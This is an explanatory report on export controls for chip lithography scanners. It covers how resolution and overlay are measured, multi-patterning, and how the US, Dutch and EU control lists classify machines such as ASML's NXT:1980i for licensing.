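# Capability-Based Export Controls on Chip Lithography Tools

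## What is being controlled, and what forms can a control take?

Lithography tools are the machines that print the pattern of a chip onto silicon. A few companies in the Netherlands and Japan make the advanced ones, and the American, Dutch and Japanese governments restrict their export, mainly with China in mind. Any such restriction must specify which machines need a government's permission to leave the country. A capability-based control identifies them by measured properties of the machine, such as the wavelength of its light. A government can also identify them by the generation of chip that the machine will make, or by who will use the machine and for what.

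Where to draw the line is in dispute as of December 2026. The US Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would tighten the limits on a whole class of Dutch and Japanese machines. The Dutch trade minister told parliament on 26 November that the government opposes the bill's reach beyond American borders, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First' tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

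### How a scanner prints a chip

Most advanced lithography tools are scanners. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, explains on its website that a scanner is essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at four times its final size. Optics then shrink the image and focus it onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Each exposure fills one field of the wafer, at most 26 by 33 mm on the scanners in *Lineup*, the product page of Nikon, ASML's Japanese competitor. The machine then shifts the wafer to print the next field, repeating this until the wafer is full. Nikon's fastest immersion model processes at least 280 wafers an hour at 96 fields each, or more than seven exposures a second.

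Exposure is one of about seven steps in making each layer of a chip. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the chipmaker deposits a material on the wafer, coats it with light-sensitive photoresist, exposes it, bakes and develops it, etches away whatever the resist leaves bare, sometimes bombards the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist. The chipmaker repeats this cycle 100 or more times to make a chip, and a wafer can spend six months in the factory. Each layer has to line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres. The placement error, called overlay, is one of the measurements on which the current rules depend.

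Some layers have much finer patterns than others, so a factory uses several types of machine side by side. The types differ mainly in the wavelength of their light, since a shorter wavelength prints smaller features. The feature sizes below come from ASML's *Light and lasers* and *EUV lithography systems*, except the one for dry 193 nm machines, which comes from Nikon.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | Smallest feature | Makers |
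|---|---|---|---|
| i-line (mercury lamp) | 365 nm | 220 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Dry DUV, krypton fluoride laser | 248 nm | 80 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Dry DUV, argon fluoride laser | 193 nm | 65 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| Immersion DUV, argon fluoride laser | 193 nm | 38 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV (NXE series) | 13.5 nm | 13 nm | ASML |

A dry deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanner has only air between its last lens and the wafer. An immersion scanner keeps a thin layer of water there, which raises the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Nikon's scanners show the effect of the water. The dry 193 nm models have an NA of 0.92 and resolve 65 nm, while the immersion models, which use the same laser, have an NA of 1.35 and resolve 38 nm.

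Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength less than a fourteenth of that. ASML's machines make it by hitting falling droplets of molten tin with laser pulses 50,000 times a second, and the plasma from each droplet emits the light.

Chipmakers can use an immersion scanner to make features finer than 38 nm by building one layer out of two or more exposures or process steps, a method called multi-patterning. Graphien (2023), a pseudonymous author with decades in the chip industry, writes in *Litho World & Commerce*, a primer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that a handful of critical layers at the 7 nm node need three to four passes. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and its label no longer matches any one length on the chip. EUV can print each of these critical layers in one exposure, with fewer masks and steps. ASML's NXE machines resolve 13 nm, and chipmakers use them for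 the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes.

ASML is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines, so a control on EUV concerns one company, and a control on immersion scanners concerns mainly ASML and Nikon. Canon's *Creating Manufacturing Innovations for a Connected World*, the company's overview of its equipment, includes no 193 nm machine, but it does include a nanoimprint tool, which stamps the pattern into the resist instead of projecting it. ASML reports that the older DUV machines print most of the layers in microchips, and that about 95% of all the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use.

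### How an export control works

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls on commercial goods, explained why it restricts these machines in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It considers advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, critical to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems, supercomputing, surveillance and artificial intelligence, including AI for military decisions and logistics. BIS also argues that China deliberately blurs the boundary between its commercial firms and its military programmes. The Government of the Netherlands gave a similar but shorter explanation in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), writing that such chips can make a key contribution to certain advanced military applications.

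Export controls start with a control list, which describes each kind of item in technical terms and gives it a code. On the US list, the code is an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and lithography equipment falls under ECCN 3B001.f. A manufacturer compares its machine with the entry. If the machine fits the description and the rules require a licence for that item and destination, the manufacturer must obtain one before shipping.

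Countries differ in whether their export controls target particular destinations. In 2023 BIS applied its new requirements for chipmaking equipment to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Dutch requirement does not formally single out any country.

Whether a licence requirement works as a ban depends on the licence review policy, the standing instruction to officials on how to decide applications. The policy can range from a presumption of approval to case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. When the Netherlands extended its requirement to more DUV machines in September 2024, the government said it would judge each application separately, "so this is not an export ban", according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. For EUV, a licence requirement has had the effect of a ban, because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its best EUV machines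 to Chinese customers, as Reuters reported in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, which the broker XM republished.

BIS writes and enforces the US rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the Netherlands, the orders come from the minister responsible for foreign trade, and exporters apply to the Central Import and Export Office, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers the licences under its foreign exchange and trade law. Nikon warns customers that every lithography machine on its product page, even the i-line steppers, needs official authorisation to leave Japan.

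Thirty-three countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 to coordinate their national controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civil and military uses. Members agree on common lists by consensus, and each applies them under its own law and at its own discretion. Consensus can be slow or impossible to reach, and governments have imposed controls without it. Many companies and associations told BIS that it should have secured multilateral support first, partly because buyers could turn to foreign suppliers that the control did not cover. BIS answered that the security concern was too urgent to wait and that it was acting in anticipation of a Wassenaar agreement.

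The European Union did something similar two years later. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the EU control list in force since 15 November 2025 covers items from the multilateral regimes and adds some that EU member states endorsed but the regimes could not agree on unanimously. Lithography equipment is among the additions. This changed nothing for ASML because its immersion scanners already needed a Dutch licence.

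Two rules let BIS, an American agency, regulate a Dutch machine. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if US-controlled content makes up more than a set share of its value. In 2023 BIS lowered that share to 0% for one band of immersion scanners, so any US-controlled content was enough. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made items produced with certain US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on such technology, even if the items contain no American parts. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this rule's reach over chipmaking equipment.

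### Three ways to control one scanner

These powers apply, for example, to ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:1980i, an immersion scanner from roughly the middle of the company's range. According to Graphien, chipmakers used the 1980Di version to make logic chips at the 10 nm node and 18 nm DRAM, the working memory of computers.

A control by measured performance covers any machine that meets set numerical thresholds. The slide deck *EU Export Controls regulatory updates* reproduces the new EU entry, which is of this type. It covers every scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, and therefore all EUV. At 193 nm or longer, it covers a scanner only if the machine can resolve 45 nm or less and has an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, measured on a single machine. The 1980i easily meets the resolution condition, but its overlay is slightly above 1.50 nm. This is why Graphien found that the Dutch rule of 2023,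 which has the same overlay limit, left it free for export. The US rule of October 2023 added a second overlay band that reaches up to 2.4 nm, which includes the 1980i. Neither result depends on the buyer or the buyer's plans, and changing the overlay limit by less than a nanometre can change whether a whole product line is controlled.

A control by process node depends on which chips the machine will be used to make. The US rules of October 2022 set thresholds for three kinds of chip, which Graphien summarises as logic at 14 nm or less with FinFETs (transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin), DRAM at 18 nm or less, and NAND flash storage with 128 or more layers. BIS later defined all three as "advanced-node integrated circuits". Under a pure node control, a 1980i bound for a 28 nm logic factory would need no licence, while the same machine bound for a 14 nm production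 line would. Because the scanner can do both jobs, the exporter cannot tell from its data sheet whether a licence is needed, and has to know what the factory makes or intends to make. A legislator could instead write the node into the description of the machine, covering any scanner "capable of" 14 nm production, but would then have to define "capable" when chipmakers can use multi-patterning.

End-use controls depend on what the equipment will be used for, and end-user controls depend on who will receive it. An end-use control might require a licence for any equipment that will help to build a supercomputer or develop new chipmaking tools. An end-user control applies to named organisations. The best-known example is the Entity List, a US register of organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. Under such a control, an exporter could send the 1980i to one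 Chinese chipmaker without a licence but need one to send it to another. These controls can apply regardless of a machine's technical level, so they can cover an old dry scanner or a spare part that no performance threshold would catch.

Actual rules combine these forms. In October 2023 BIS issued revised list entries for chipmaking equipment, together with an Entity List rule and a companion regulation, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). That regulation describes the earlier controls as a new list entry for equipment alongside end-use controls on the "development" and "production" of three types of advanced-node chip. The node is therefore part of an end-use control in US law. BIS also restricts how American citizens and companies may support such production, which affects service engineers as well as shipments.

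A single licence application can also involve more than one form of control. The tool's performance determines whether the exporter must apply, and its end use helps determine whether the licence is granted. BIS states that its review policies consider the end use and how easily the buyer could get a replacement elsewhere. The 1980i has been subject to several of these arrangements. The 2023 Dutch licence requirement did not cover it, but the US rule of that October brought it under American licensing through the 0% de minimis provision. In September 2024 the Netherlands added the 1970i and 1980i to its own list. The US provision does not apply when the exporting country controls the machine itself, so ASML (2024) announced that it would from then on apply for these licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

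## Which measurements show what a lithography tool can do?

The 1980i falls under some of these rules and not others because of its resolution and overlay. Resolution is the finest dense pattern a scanner can print in a single exposure, and it depends mostly on the light and the lens. Overlay depends on mechanics, temperature control and software. It limits how far a chipmaker can go beyond the scanner's resolution by combining several exposures.

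### Resolution

Engineers calculate resolution with a formula that Lord Rayleigh, a British physicist, developed in the nineteenth century:

R = k1 × λ / NA

R is the half pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a pattern of equally wide lines and spaces. λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture of the lens. k1 covers everything else that affects how fine the pattern is, including the angle at which light reaches the mask, the mask's design and the photoresist's response. Better technique lowers k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

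The limit comes from diffraction. *Depth of Focus*, a set of handbook pages on optical lithography, derives the formula from a mask of parallel lines with pitch p, which splits the light into beams called diffraction orders. The zero order goes straight through. A first order leaves on each side of it at an angle θ, where sin θ = λ/p, so finer lines send the first orders out at wider angles. A single beam carries no information about the spacing of the lines, so the lens has to collect at least two orders, which interfere at the wafer and recreate the pattern.

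If the light hits the mask straight on, the first orders enter the lens only when λ/p is no larger than NA. The smallest printable pitch is then λ/NA and the half pitch is 0.5 × λ/NA, so k1 is 0.5. Tilting the light lets the zero order enter at one edge of the lens and a first order at the opposite edge, so the angle between the two beams can be about twice as wide. This reduces the smallest pitch to λ/(2 × NA) and k1 to 0.25. At any finer pitch, only one order fits into the lens and the image disappears.

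Chipmakers get close to this limit with dipole illumination, which lights the mask from two small spots at opposite edges of the lens's range. The spots cannot have zero size, so Mack (2004), in *Got a Litho Question?*, put the practical limit at about 0.28. Dipole light prints its finest lines in one direction only. Four spots on the diagonals can print both vertical and horizontal lines, but the smallest pitch grows by a factor of the square root of two, which raises the theoretical limit to about 0.35.

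For a 193 nm scanner with an NA of 1.35, λ/NA is 143 nm. A k1 of 0.25 gives a half pitch of 36 nm, while 0.35 gives 50 nm. ASML's product page for one version of the 1980i, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, lists 38 nm with dipole illumination, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.27. Because the half pitch depends so heavily on k1, the legal definition of resolution has to fix k1 at one value.

Printing is harder at a low k1. In *Optical lithography* (2006), Burn Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, considered 0.8 an easy operating point and reported that factories had got down to 0.4 for logic chips and 0.35 for memory, with heavy correction of the mask patterns. The physicist Steven Brueck wrote in *Optical litho* (2004) that a lower k1 also leaves less room for variation in exposure across the image.

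The other way to improve resolution without changing the light is to raise the NA, and water in front of the lens allows a higher NA than air does. NA equals n × sin θ, where n is the refractive index of the material in front of the lens and θ is half the angle of the cone of light. Air has an index of about 1 and a sine cannot exceed 1, so a dry lens has an NA below 1. Lin found that an NA of 0.93 was already difficult and expensive to reach, and raising it to 0.99 would have improved resolution by only 6%.

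Water has an index of 1.44 at 193 nm, so a cone of light with the same sine of 0.93 gives an NA of 1.34. Mack explains that the product n × sin θ stays constant as light passes from one material to the next, so the material with the lowest index limits the NA, even though the lens and the resist have higher indices. In a dry scanner, that material is the air in the gap. Filling the gap with water raises the limit to 1.44, and Lin estimated that a real lens could reach about 1.37.

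The NXT:1965Ci, NXT:1980Di, NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i immersion scanners all have a numerical aperture of 1.35 and resolve 38 nm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* and the product pages for the other three models. Resolution therefore cannot distinguish an older immersion scanner from a newer one, though it does distinguish immersion scanners from dry ones.

### Overlay on one machine, on two machines and on the product

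The improvement from one immersion model to the next has been in overlay. In *Overlay error statistics for multiple-exposure patterning* (2019), the IBM researchers Gabor and Felix define overlay as the distance between the centre lines of two patterns that should coincide. It has a direction as well as a size, and it varies across the wafer. They summarise the measurements in one figure, the average offset plus three standard deviations, so that the error at almost every point on the wafer is within that figure. A large error reduces the contact area between features in adjoining layers, which raises electrical resistance and makes the chip slower and use more energy.

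Dedicated chuck overlay is the smallest overlay figure a manufacturer can quote. ASML's scanners have two wafer tables, or chucks, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. In a dedicated chuck test, both layers are printed on the same machine and the same chuck. Raaijmakers (2021), reporting on an ASML presentation about the NXT:2050i, describes the test. The scanner prints a 7 by 7 grid of marks in each exposure field, then prints a second layer of marks. Its own alignment sensor reads the positions in both layers, and the differences give a map of overlay errors. ASML typically exposes twelve wafers in three lots. Its best wafers on the NXT:2050i had errors of 0.7 to 0.8 nm, against a specification of 1 nm.

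Matched-machine overlay is the error when two different machines print the two layers. It is larger than the error when one machine prints both, because each scanner distorts the image slightly differently and the difference adds to the overlay error. Gabor and Felix point out that two layers with identical distortions have zero overlay error between them, however large the distortions are. A machine that prints both layers repeats much of its distortion, which cancels out. ASML measures matched-machine overlay against a reference wafer.

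The table shows both figures for four immersion scanners. The figures for three of them come from the product pages for the 1965Ci and 1980Di and from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*. The NXT:2050i figures are calculated from the percentage improvements that ASML gives for its successor, the 2100i.

| Scanner | Single machine (dedicated chuck) | Matched machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm | 4.5 nm | 1.8 |
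| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | 1.6 |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | 1.5 nm | 1.5 |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | 1.4 |

Graphien writes that using matched machines instead of a single one nearly doubles the overlay error. That is true of the oldest scanner in the table, but the increase is smaller for newer ones. Factories normally accept the larger error so they can send a wafer to whichever machine is free. The legal limits of 1.50 and 2.4 nm, however, apply to the single-machine figure.

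Even for one model and one kind of overlay, the specification and the test result can differ. When ASML (2015) launched the 1980Di, it announced a demonstrated dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2 nm, but the product page lists 1.6 nm or less. These figures are on opposite sides of the 1.50 nm limit.

On-product overlay is the overlay error on chips made in a real factory. It includes the scanner's error and errors from the rest of the process, such as those caused by warped wafers, stress in the deposited films and mistakes in the measurement itself. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* gives the requirements ASML uses when designing machines. A 7 nm process needs on-product overlay of 3.5 nm, to which the scanner may contribute at most 2.5 nm. A 5 nm process needs on-product overlay of 2.4 nm.

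Factories measure on-product overlay with separate tools. Semiconductor Engineering's *How Overlay Keeps Pace With EUV Patterning* describes the routine. After the resist is ready, a metrology tool examines targets in the scribe lines, the narrow strips between chips. Each target has one grating in the lower layer and another in the upper layer, and the tool works out the offset between them from how they scatter light. If the error is too large, the factory can strip off the resist and print the layer again. Otherwise it etches the pattern and measures again, since etching can also shift features.

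These measurements don't fully show how accurately the circuits are placed. The gratings in the targets have a pitch of several hundred nanometres, while the circuits have a pitch of 20 to 30 nm, so factories have to calibrate for the difference. Factories also measure only some points on some wafers. *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint targets* (2021) proposes targets only 400 nm across, partly because chipmakers could place them in more positions. Jan Mulkens of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that leading customers achieved overlay of 2 to 2.5 nm on the product, but that local errors in the printed features could bring the total placement error to 4 or 5 nm.

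### Printing below the resolution limit

The Rayleigh limit applies to the pitch of a pattern. A single line can be much narrower than the half pitch, for example if the chipmaker overexposes the resist or thins it afterwards. Multi-patterning uses this by printing narrow lines far apart and then adding more lines in the spaces between them.

The repeated litho-etch method fills in the remaining lines with a second exposure. Suppose a chipmaker wants lines at a pitch of 50 nm, but the finest pitch an immersion scanner can print is 76 nm. The designer splits alternate lines between two masks, so that each mask has a pitch of 100 nm, which the scanner can print. The factory prints the first mask and etches its lines into a layer below the resist. It then applies new resist, prints the second mask shifted by 50 nm, and etches again. Some patterns need more masks. For example, Lin describes a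 contact hole with close neighbours in three directions, which needs three.

Overlay now affects the dimensions of the layer itself. If the lines and gaps are each 25 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm off, the gaps alternate between 22 and 28 nm. Depending on the process, the gaps become either the metal wires or the insulation between them. Gabor and Felix explain that wires of two different widths upset the circuit's timing, and insulation that is too thin can break down.

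Errors also accumulate from mask to mask. If the factory aligns both exposures to an earlier layer instead of to each other, the error between them combines two alignment errors. When these are random and independent, the combined error is √2 times the error of one alignment, so 2.5 nm becomes 3.5 nm. If the factory aligns a later layer to only one of the two exposures, that layer's error relative to the other exposure can reach √3 times 2.5 nm, or 4.3 nm. Gabor and Felix show that this calculation often overestimates the error, because exposures from the same process tend to shift together.

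Self-aligned double patterning gets the extra lines without a second exposure. Semiconductor Digest describes the main steps:

1. The scanner prints a set of temporary lines, called mandrels.
2. A deposition tool coats them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the horizontal surfaces, which leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
4. A second etch removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing.

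Each mandrel produces two spacers, so the pitch is half of what the scanner printed. The factory can repeat the process using the spacers as mandrels, which is called self-aligned quadruple patterning. A 76 nm pitch becomes 38 nm after the first round and 19 nm after the second.

The positions of the new lines depend on the width of the mandrels and the thickness of the film, so the quality of deposition and etching matters more than overlay. If the width or thickness is off, the spaces come out unequal, a fault called pitch walk. The Belgian research centre imec set tight tolerances for pitches of 18 to 24 nm, specifying lines 7 nm wide that vary by no more than 0.5 nm, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SAQP Specs for 7nm finFETs*.

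Spacers can only produce long parallel lines. Mulkens, Hanna and colleagues (2015) note in *Overlay and edge placement control strategies for the 7nm node* that multi-patterning therefore restricts designers to one-dimensional layouts, whereas a single EUV exposure can print patterns that run in both directions. To turn the lines into a circuit, the factory has to cut them in the right places with another mask, then connect them to other layers through vertical contacts called vias. The cuts and vias need accurate overlay even if the lines did not.

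### How overlay uses up the margin for error

A chip ultimately depends on where the edges of its features end up. Edge-placement error combines errors in overlay with errors in feature width. Mack and Adel (2023) calculate it in *Overlay and Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics* for a cut through a line in a process roughly equivalent to the industry's 5 nm node.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning produces the lines at a pitch of 28 nm, with each line and each space 14 nm wide. The opening that cuts a line measures 28 nm across the line. When perfectly centred, it extends (28 − 14)/2 = 7 nm beyond the line on each side, leaving 7 nm between it and each neighbouring line. An overlay error of 7 nm would leave the line partly uncut and bring the opening to the edge of the next line. A bigger opening would not help, because it would start closer to the neighbouring lines.

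Random variation takes up most of those 7 nm. In one of Mack and Adel's cases, the standard deviations are 1.2 nm for the cut width, 0.92 nm for the line width and 1.0 nm for the overlay. A width error moves each edge by half its amount, so the combined standard deviation at an edge is √(0.6² + 0.46² + 1.0²), or 1.25 nm. Keeping failures to one cut in a million requires a margin of about 4.8 standard deviations, or 6 nm, which leaves 1 nm in either direction for steady overlay error.

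The next table applies the same formula to other pitches, with the same random errors and with openings twice as wide as the line.

| Pitch | Margin on each side | Needed for random errors | Left for steady overlay error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 nm | 20 nm | 6 nm | 14 nm |
| 40 nm | 10 nm | 6 nm | 4 nm |
| 32 nm | 8 nm | 6 nm | 2 nm |
| 28 nm | 7 nm | 6 nm | 1 nm |
| 24 nm | 6 nm | 6 nm | 0 nm |

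Halving the pitch from 80 to 40 nm cuts the allowance for steady overlay error by more than two thirds, and at 24 nm no allowance is left. A small increase in random overlay error also reduces the allowance sharply. At a pitch of 28 nm, it shrinks from 1 nm to about 0.25 nm when the standard deviation of the random error rises from 1.0 to 1.2 nm. The real allowance is somewhat smaller, because this calculation leaves out failures in which the cut reaches a neighbouring line.

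Chipmakers can also make vias partly self-aligned. The industry's technology roadmap, ITRS (2015), describes contact holes whose sides follow existing features in the layer instead of the edges of the printed hole. A small shift in the printed hole then does not move the finished one. The size of the printed hole becomes less critical, but edge placement, which includes overlay, still matters. The roadmap's successor, IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), forecasts greater use of fully self-aligned vias because they reduce edge-placement error.

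Graphien goes further and writes that self-aligned integration makes tight overlay control unnecessary. This is true of the spacing between spacer-made lines and partly true of vias, but it seems too strong for a whole chip, because the cuts in Mack and Adel's example go through self-aligned lines and still have only 1 nm to spare. EUV has not removed the overlay problem either. IRDS concludes that EUV will not replace multi-patterning and that chipmakers will probably use double patterning with EUV too.

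### Throughput, focus and uptime

The lithography thresholds leave out several properties that determine how many working chips a factory gets for its money. The most obvious is throughput. The 1980Di exposes 275 wafers an hour, but if a layer needs four exposures, it can finish that layer on at most 69 wafers an hour, before counting the extra etching and deposition. Lin estimated that double exposure reduces a scanner's throughput by at least 40% unless the manufacturer optimises the machine for it. A faster scanner therefore makes multi-patterning cheaper, even with the same resolution and overlay.

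Throughput and overlay also trade off against each other. ASML's Bart Paarhuis said at the NXT:2050i presentation that shortening the sensor measurements is an easy way to make a scanner faster, but it worsens overlay and focus. The NXT:2000i had time to measure 28 alignment marks on each wafer at 275 wafers an hour. At 295 wafers an hour there would have been time for only 20, but ASML's engineers sped up the measurements enough to fit in 55. Graphien notes that a chipmaker can also run the scanner more slowly and measure more marks to get better overlay than in normal production. Reprinting bad layers helps too, but a factory that reworks 30% of its wafers needs about 30% more scanners.

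Focus affects how many of the printed chips work. The height range within which the image stays sharp, called the depth of focus, is roughly k2 × λ/NA², where k2 is another process factor. This approximation holds only for small NA, but it shows that raising NA reduces depth of focus faster than it improves resolution. A wafer's surface can vary in height by as much as 1,000 nm, so the scanner maps it beforehand and adjusts focus during exposure. ASML announced focus uniformity better than 10 nm for the 1980Di.

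At a given resolution, immersion lithography, which exposes the wafer through water, gives a greater depth of focus than dry exposure, which uses air. Lin compared the two methods on one layer of a test memory chip. Immersion yielded 72 good chips out of 142 and dry exposure 62, even though the water caused extra defects. This was a small research lot, so the size of the difference means little.

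Uptime also affects whether a factory can get the better single-machine overlay in production. To do so, the factory could send each wafer back to the same scanner for every difficult layer, but if that scanner broke down, all of its wafers would have to wait. ASML lists the 1980Di's uptime as above 97%, which is fewer than 11 days of downtime a year. Graphien argues that this reliability makes it practical to return wafers to the same scanner for a few critical layers.

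### Separating advanced tools from mature ones

Wavelength gives the clearest separation, since IRDS describes advanced logic chips as dependent on EUV.

Among DUV machines, resolution singles out the immersion scanners, but both advanced and mature factories use them. In 2006 Lin expected immersion to print the 45 nm and 32 nm generations of logic in single exposures, and these are mature processes today. Overlay alone would not separate advanced from mature production either. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470* describes a dry scanner with a maximum NA of only 0.93 but on-product overlay better than 4.5 nm.

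Single-machine overlay is the most informative figure for a machine that already has immersion resolution. A common rule of thumb, also used by Lin, sets the permissible overlay error at a third of the smallest feature. Lin's 32 nm generation has a half pitch of 45 nm, so it can tolerate an error of about 15 nm. Every scanner in the overlay table is several times better than this, even when two different machines expose the layers. The difference between 2.5 nm and 0.9 nm matters mainly for multi-patterning and for layers that have to line up with EUV exposures, both of which are used in making advanced chips.

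Mature factories also buy the newer machines, for reasons unrelated to advanced production. ASML recommends the NXT:1980Fi, which exposes 330 wafers an hour, to customers who want faster printing and lower running costs. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, chipmakers use it for moderately critical layers in both advanced and mature processes. Its matched-machine overlay is 2.5 nm, equal to ASML's scanner budget for a 7 nm process. AnandTech reported that the 1980D could also meet the 7 nm requirement. Advanced and mature uses therefore overlap most around the 1980 series, which has a single-machine overlay of about 1.6 nm, and no threshold set in that range would restrict only advanced production.

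A machine's overlay can also change over its life. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* advertises packages that can upgrade any NXT scanner to the latest technology.

For flash memory, neither resolution nor overlay separates advanced from mature production. Manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking more layers of cells, which have relatively large features. IRDS finds that manufacturers do not need finer resolution to make progress, and Graphien adds that they can keep stacking with any immersion scanner, even an old one.

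## How do current rules turn these measurements into licence requirements?

Governments use only a few of these measurements to decide which scanners need a licence. The American control list uses wavelength, lens numerical aperture and single-machine overlay. The EU list has the same resolution limit and the stricter of the two American overlay limits.

### Classifying a scanner under the American list

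*The Commerce Control List* of the Bureau of Industry and Security, in its text of August 2026, divides optical scanners among three entries. An exporter can find the right one in four steps:

1. Check that the machine is a stepper or scanner that exposes wafers with light or X-rays. (A stepper exposes a whole field at once, while a scanner sweeps across it.) Imprint tools and electron-beam writers have separate paragraphs.
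2. Check the wavelength. If it is shorter than 193 nm, the machine falls under 3B001.f.1, whatever its other figures.
3. If the wavelength is 193 nm or longer, calculate the minimum resolvable feature (MRF). If this is above 45 nm, the machine falls under 3B991.
4. If the MRF is 45 nm or less, look up the maximum dedicated chuck overlay. A machine at 1.50 nm or less falls under 3B001.f.1, and one above 1.50 but no higher than 2.40 nm falls under 3B993.f.1. Anything above 2.40 nm falls under 3B991.

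A DUV scanner falls under 3B001.f.1 or 3B993.f.1 only if it meets both the resolution and the overlay conditions. These entries therefore exclude dry scanners, even those with excellent overlay, and immersion scanners with poor overlay.

Licence requirements differ greatly between entries. A machine under 3B001.f.1 needs a licence for Macau and for every country under a US arms embargo, including China. The usual exception for low-value shipments does not apply, and the entry also covers components and accessories "specially designed" for the machine. Transfers within those destinations, which BIS defines as a change of end user or end use, need a licence too. A Chinese chipmaker would therefore need a licence to pass its scanner on to another company, but the supplier can move a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the factory that ordered it without a second licence.

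3B993.f.1 has no licence requirement for China as a whole. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on who will receive the machine and what they will make with it. 3B991, the residual entry, covers almost any other lithography machine, even i-line machines at 365 nm, because a wavelength below 400 nm is enough to qualify. BIS controls 3B991 only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not create a licence requirement for China.

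From October 2023 until December 2024, both overlay tiers were in 3B001.f.1. BIS then moved the 1.50 to 2.40 nm tier into a new entry, 3B993, together with six other kinds of chipmaking equipment. It explained that these items help to make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in other production, so they did not warrant a nationwide licence requirement or a presumption of denial. It considered the items left in 3B001 to be used exclusively for advanced production or designed specifically for it. Moving the 1.50 to 2.40 nm tier fits the engineering evidence that advanced and mature uses overlap most around the 1980 series.

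### The resolution condition in practice

The legal definition of resolution is a version of the Rayleigh formula with one term fixed:

MRF = wavelength × K / maximum NA

K replaces k1 in the formula, and the list sets it at 0.25, the physical limit for a single exposure. The MRF is therefore the finest half pitch that a chipmaker could theoretically print in one exposure with the tool's lens and light source. It is slightly lower than the advertised resolution. For ASML's immersion scanners, the formula gives 193 × 0.25 / 1.35, or 35.7 nm, while ASML lists 38 nm.

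Fixing K makes the classification independent of the buyer's skill. A chipmaker with better masks or illumination can print finer patterns, but the MRF stays the same because it depends only on the laser and the lens. An exporter can calculate the MRF from two numbers on the data sheet.

The choice of K strongly affects which machines the 45 nm limit covers. The American entry used a K of 0.35 before the October 2023 rule. The table compares the two values for three combinations of light and lens.

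| Scanner | NA | MRF with K = 0.25 | MRF with K = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm, immersion | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 50.0 nm |
| 193 nm, dry | 0.93 | 51.9 nm | 72.6 nm |
| 248 nm, dry | 0.93 | 66.7 nm | 93.3 nm |

With K at 0.25, a 193 nm scanner reaches 45 nm when its NA is about 1.07. A dry lens has an NA below 1, so its MRF cannot go below about 48 nm and no dry scanner can meet the condition. Every immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35 meets it easily. The 45 nm limit is in effect a test for immersion, although the word does not appear in the regulatory paragraph. An immersion scanner with an NA below 1.07 would not meet the condition, but no current model has an NA that low.

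With K at 0.35, the same limit required an NA of 1.50. Water allows at most 1.44, so no 193 nm immersion scanner could have met the condition. The old entry covered EUV scanners by wavelength but did not cover any DUV scanner on the market.

BIS appears to have lowered K in the October 2023 rule. That rule added the overlay tier up to 2.40 nm and extended controls to ASML's 1980i, which has an NA of 1.35. At a K of 0.35, or any K above about 0.31, the 1980i would not have met the resolution condition whatever its overlay, and neither overlay tier would have covered any tools.

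In December 2024, BIS addressed the chipmaker's technique separately by adding an entry for computational lithography software, which adjusts the mask pattern to compensate for distortions in printing. BIS noted that such software can let DUV scanners print features smaller than 40 nm and help split one layer among several masks. These improvements lower the real k1, which the MRF formula leaves out.

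### The overlay condition in practice

The overlay condition decides the classification of every current immersion scanner, since they all have the same MRF. BIS defines dedicated chuck overlay as how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern to one that the same "lithographic system" printed earlier, and treats the term as a synonym for single machine overlay. This definition is looser than ASML's test, which also requires the same chuck for both layers, so the two definitions could give slightly different figures.

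The definition also doesn't specify which statistic to use for scanners. The list gives only a number of nanometres, although it specifies "mean + 3 sigma", the usual statistic for overlay, for electron-beam writers and mask-making tools. No rule specifies how many wafers or which points the manufacturer must measure.

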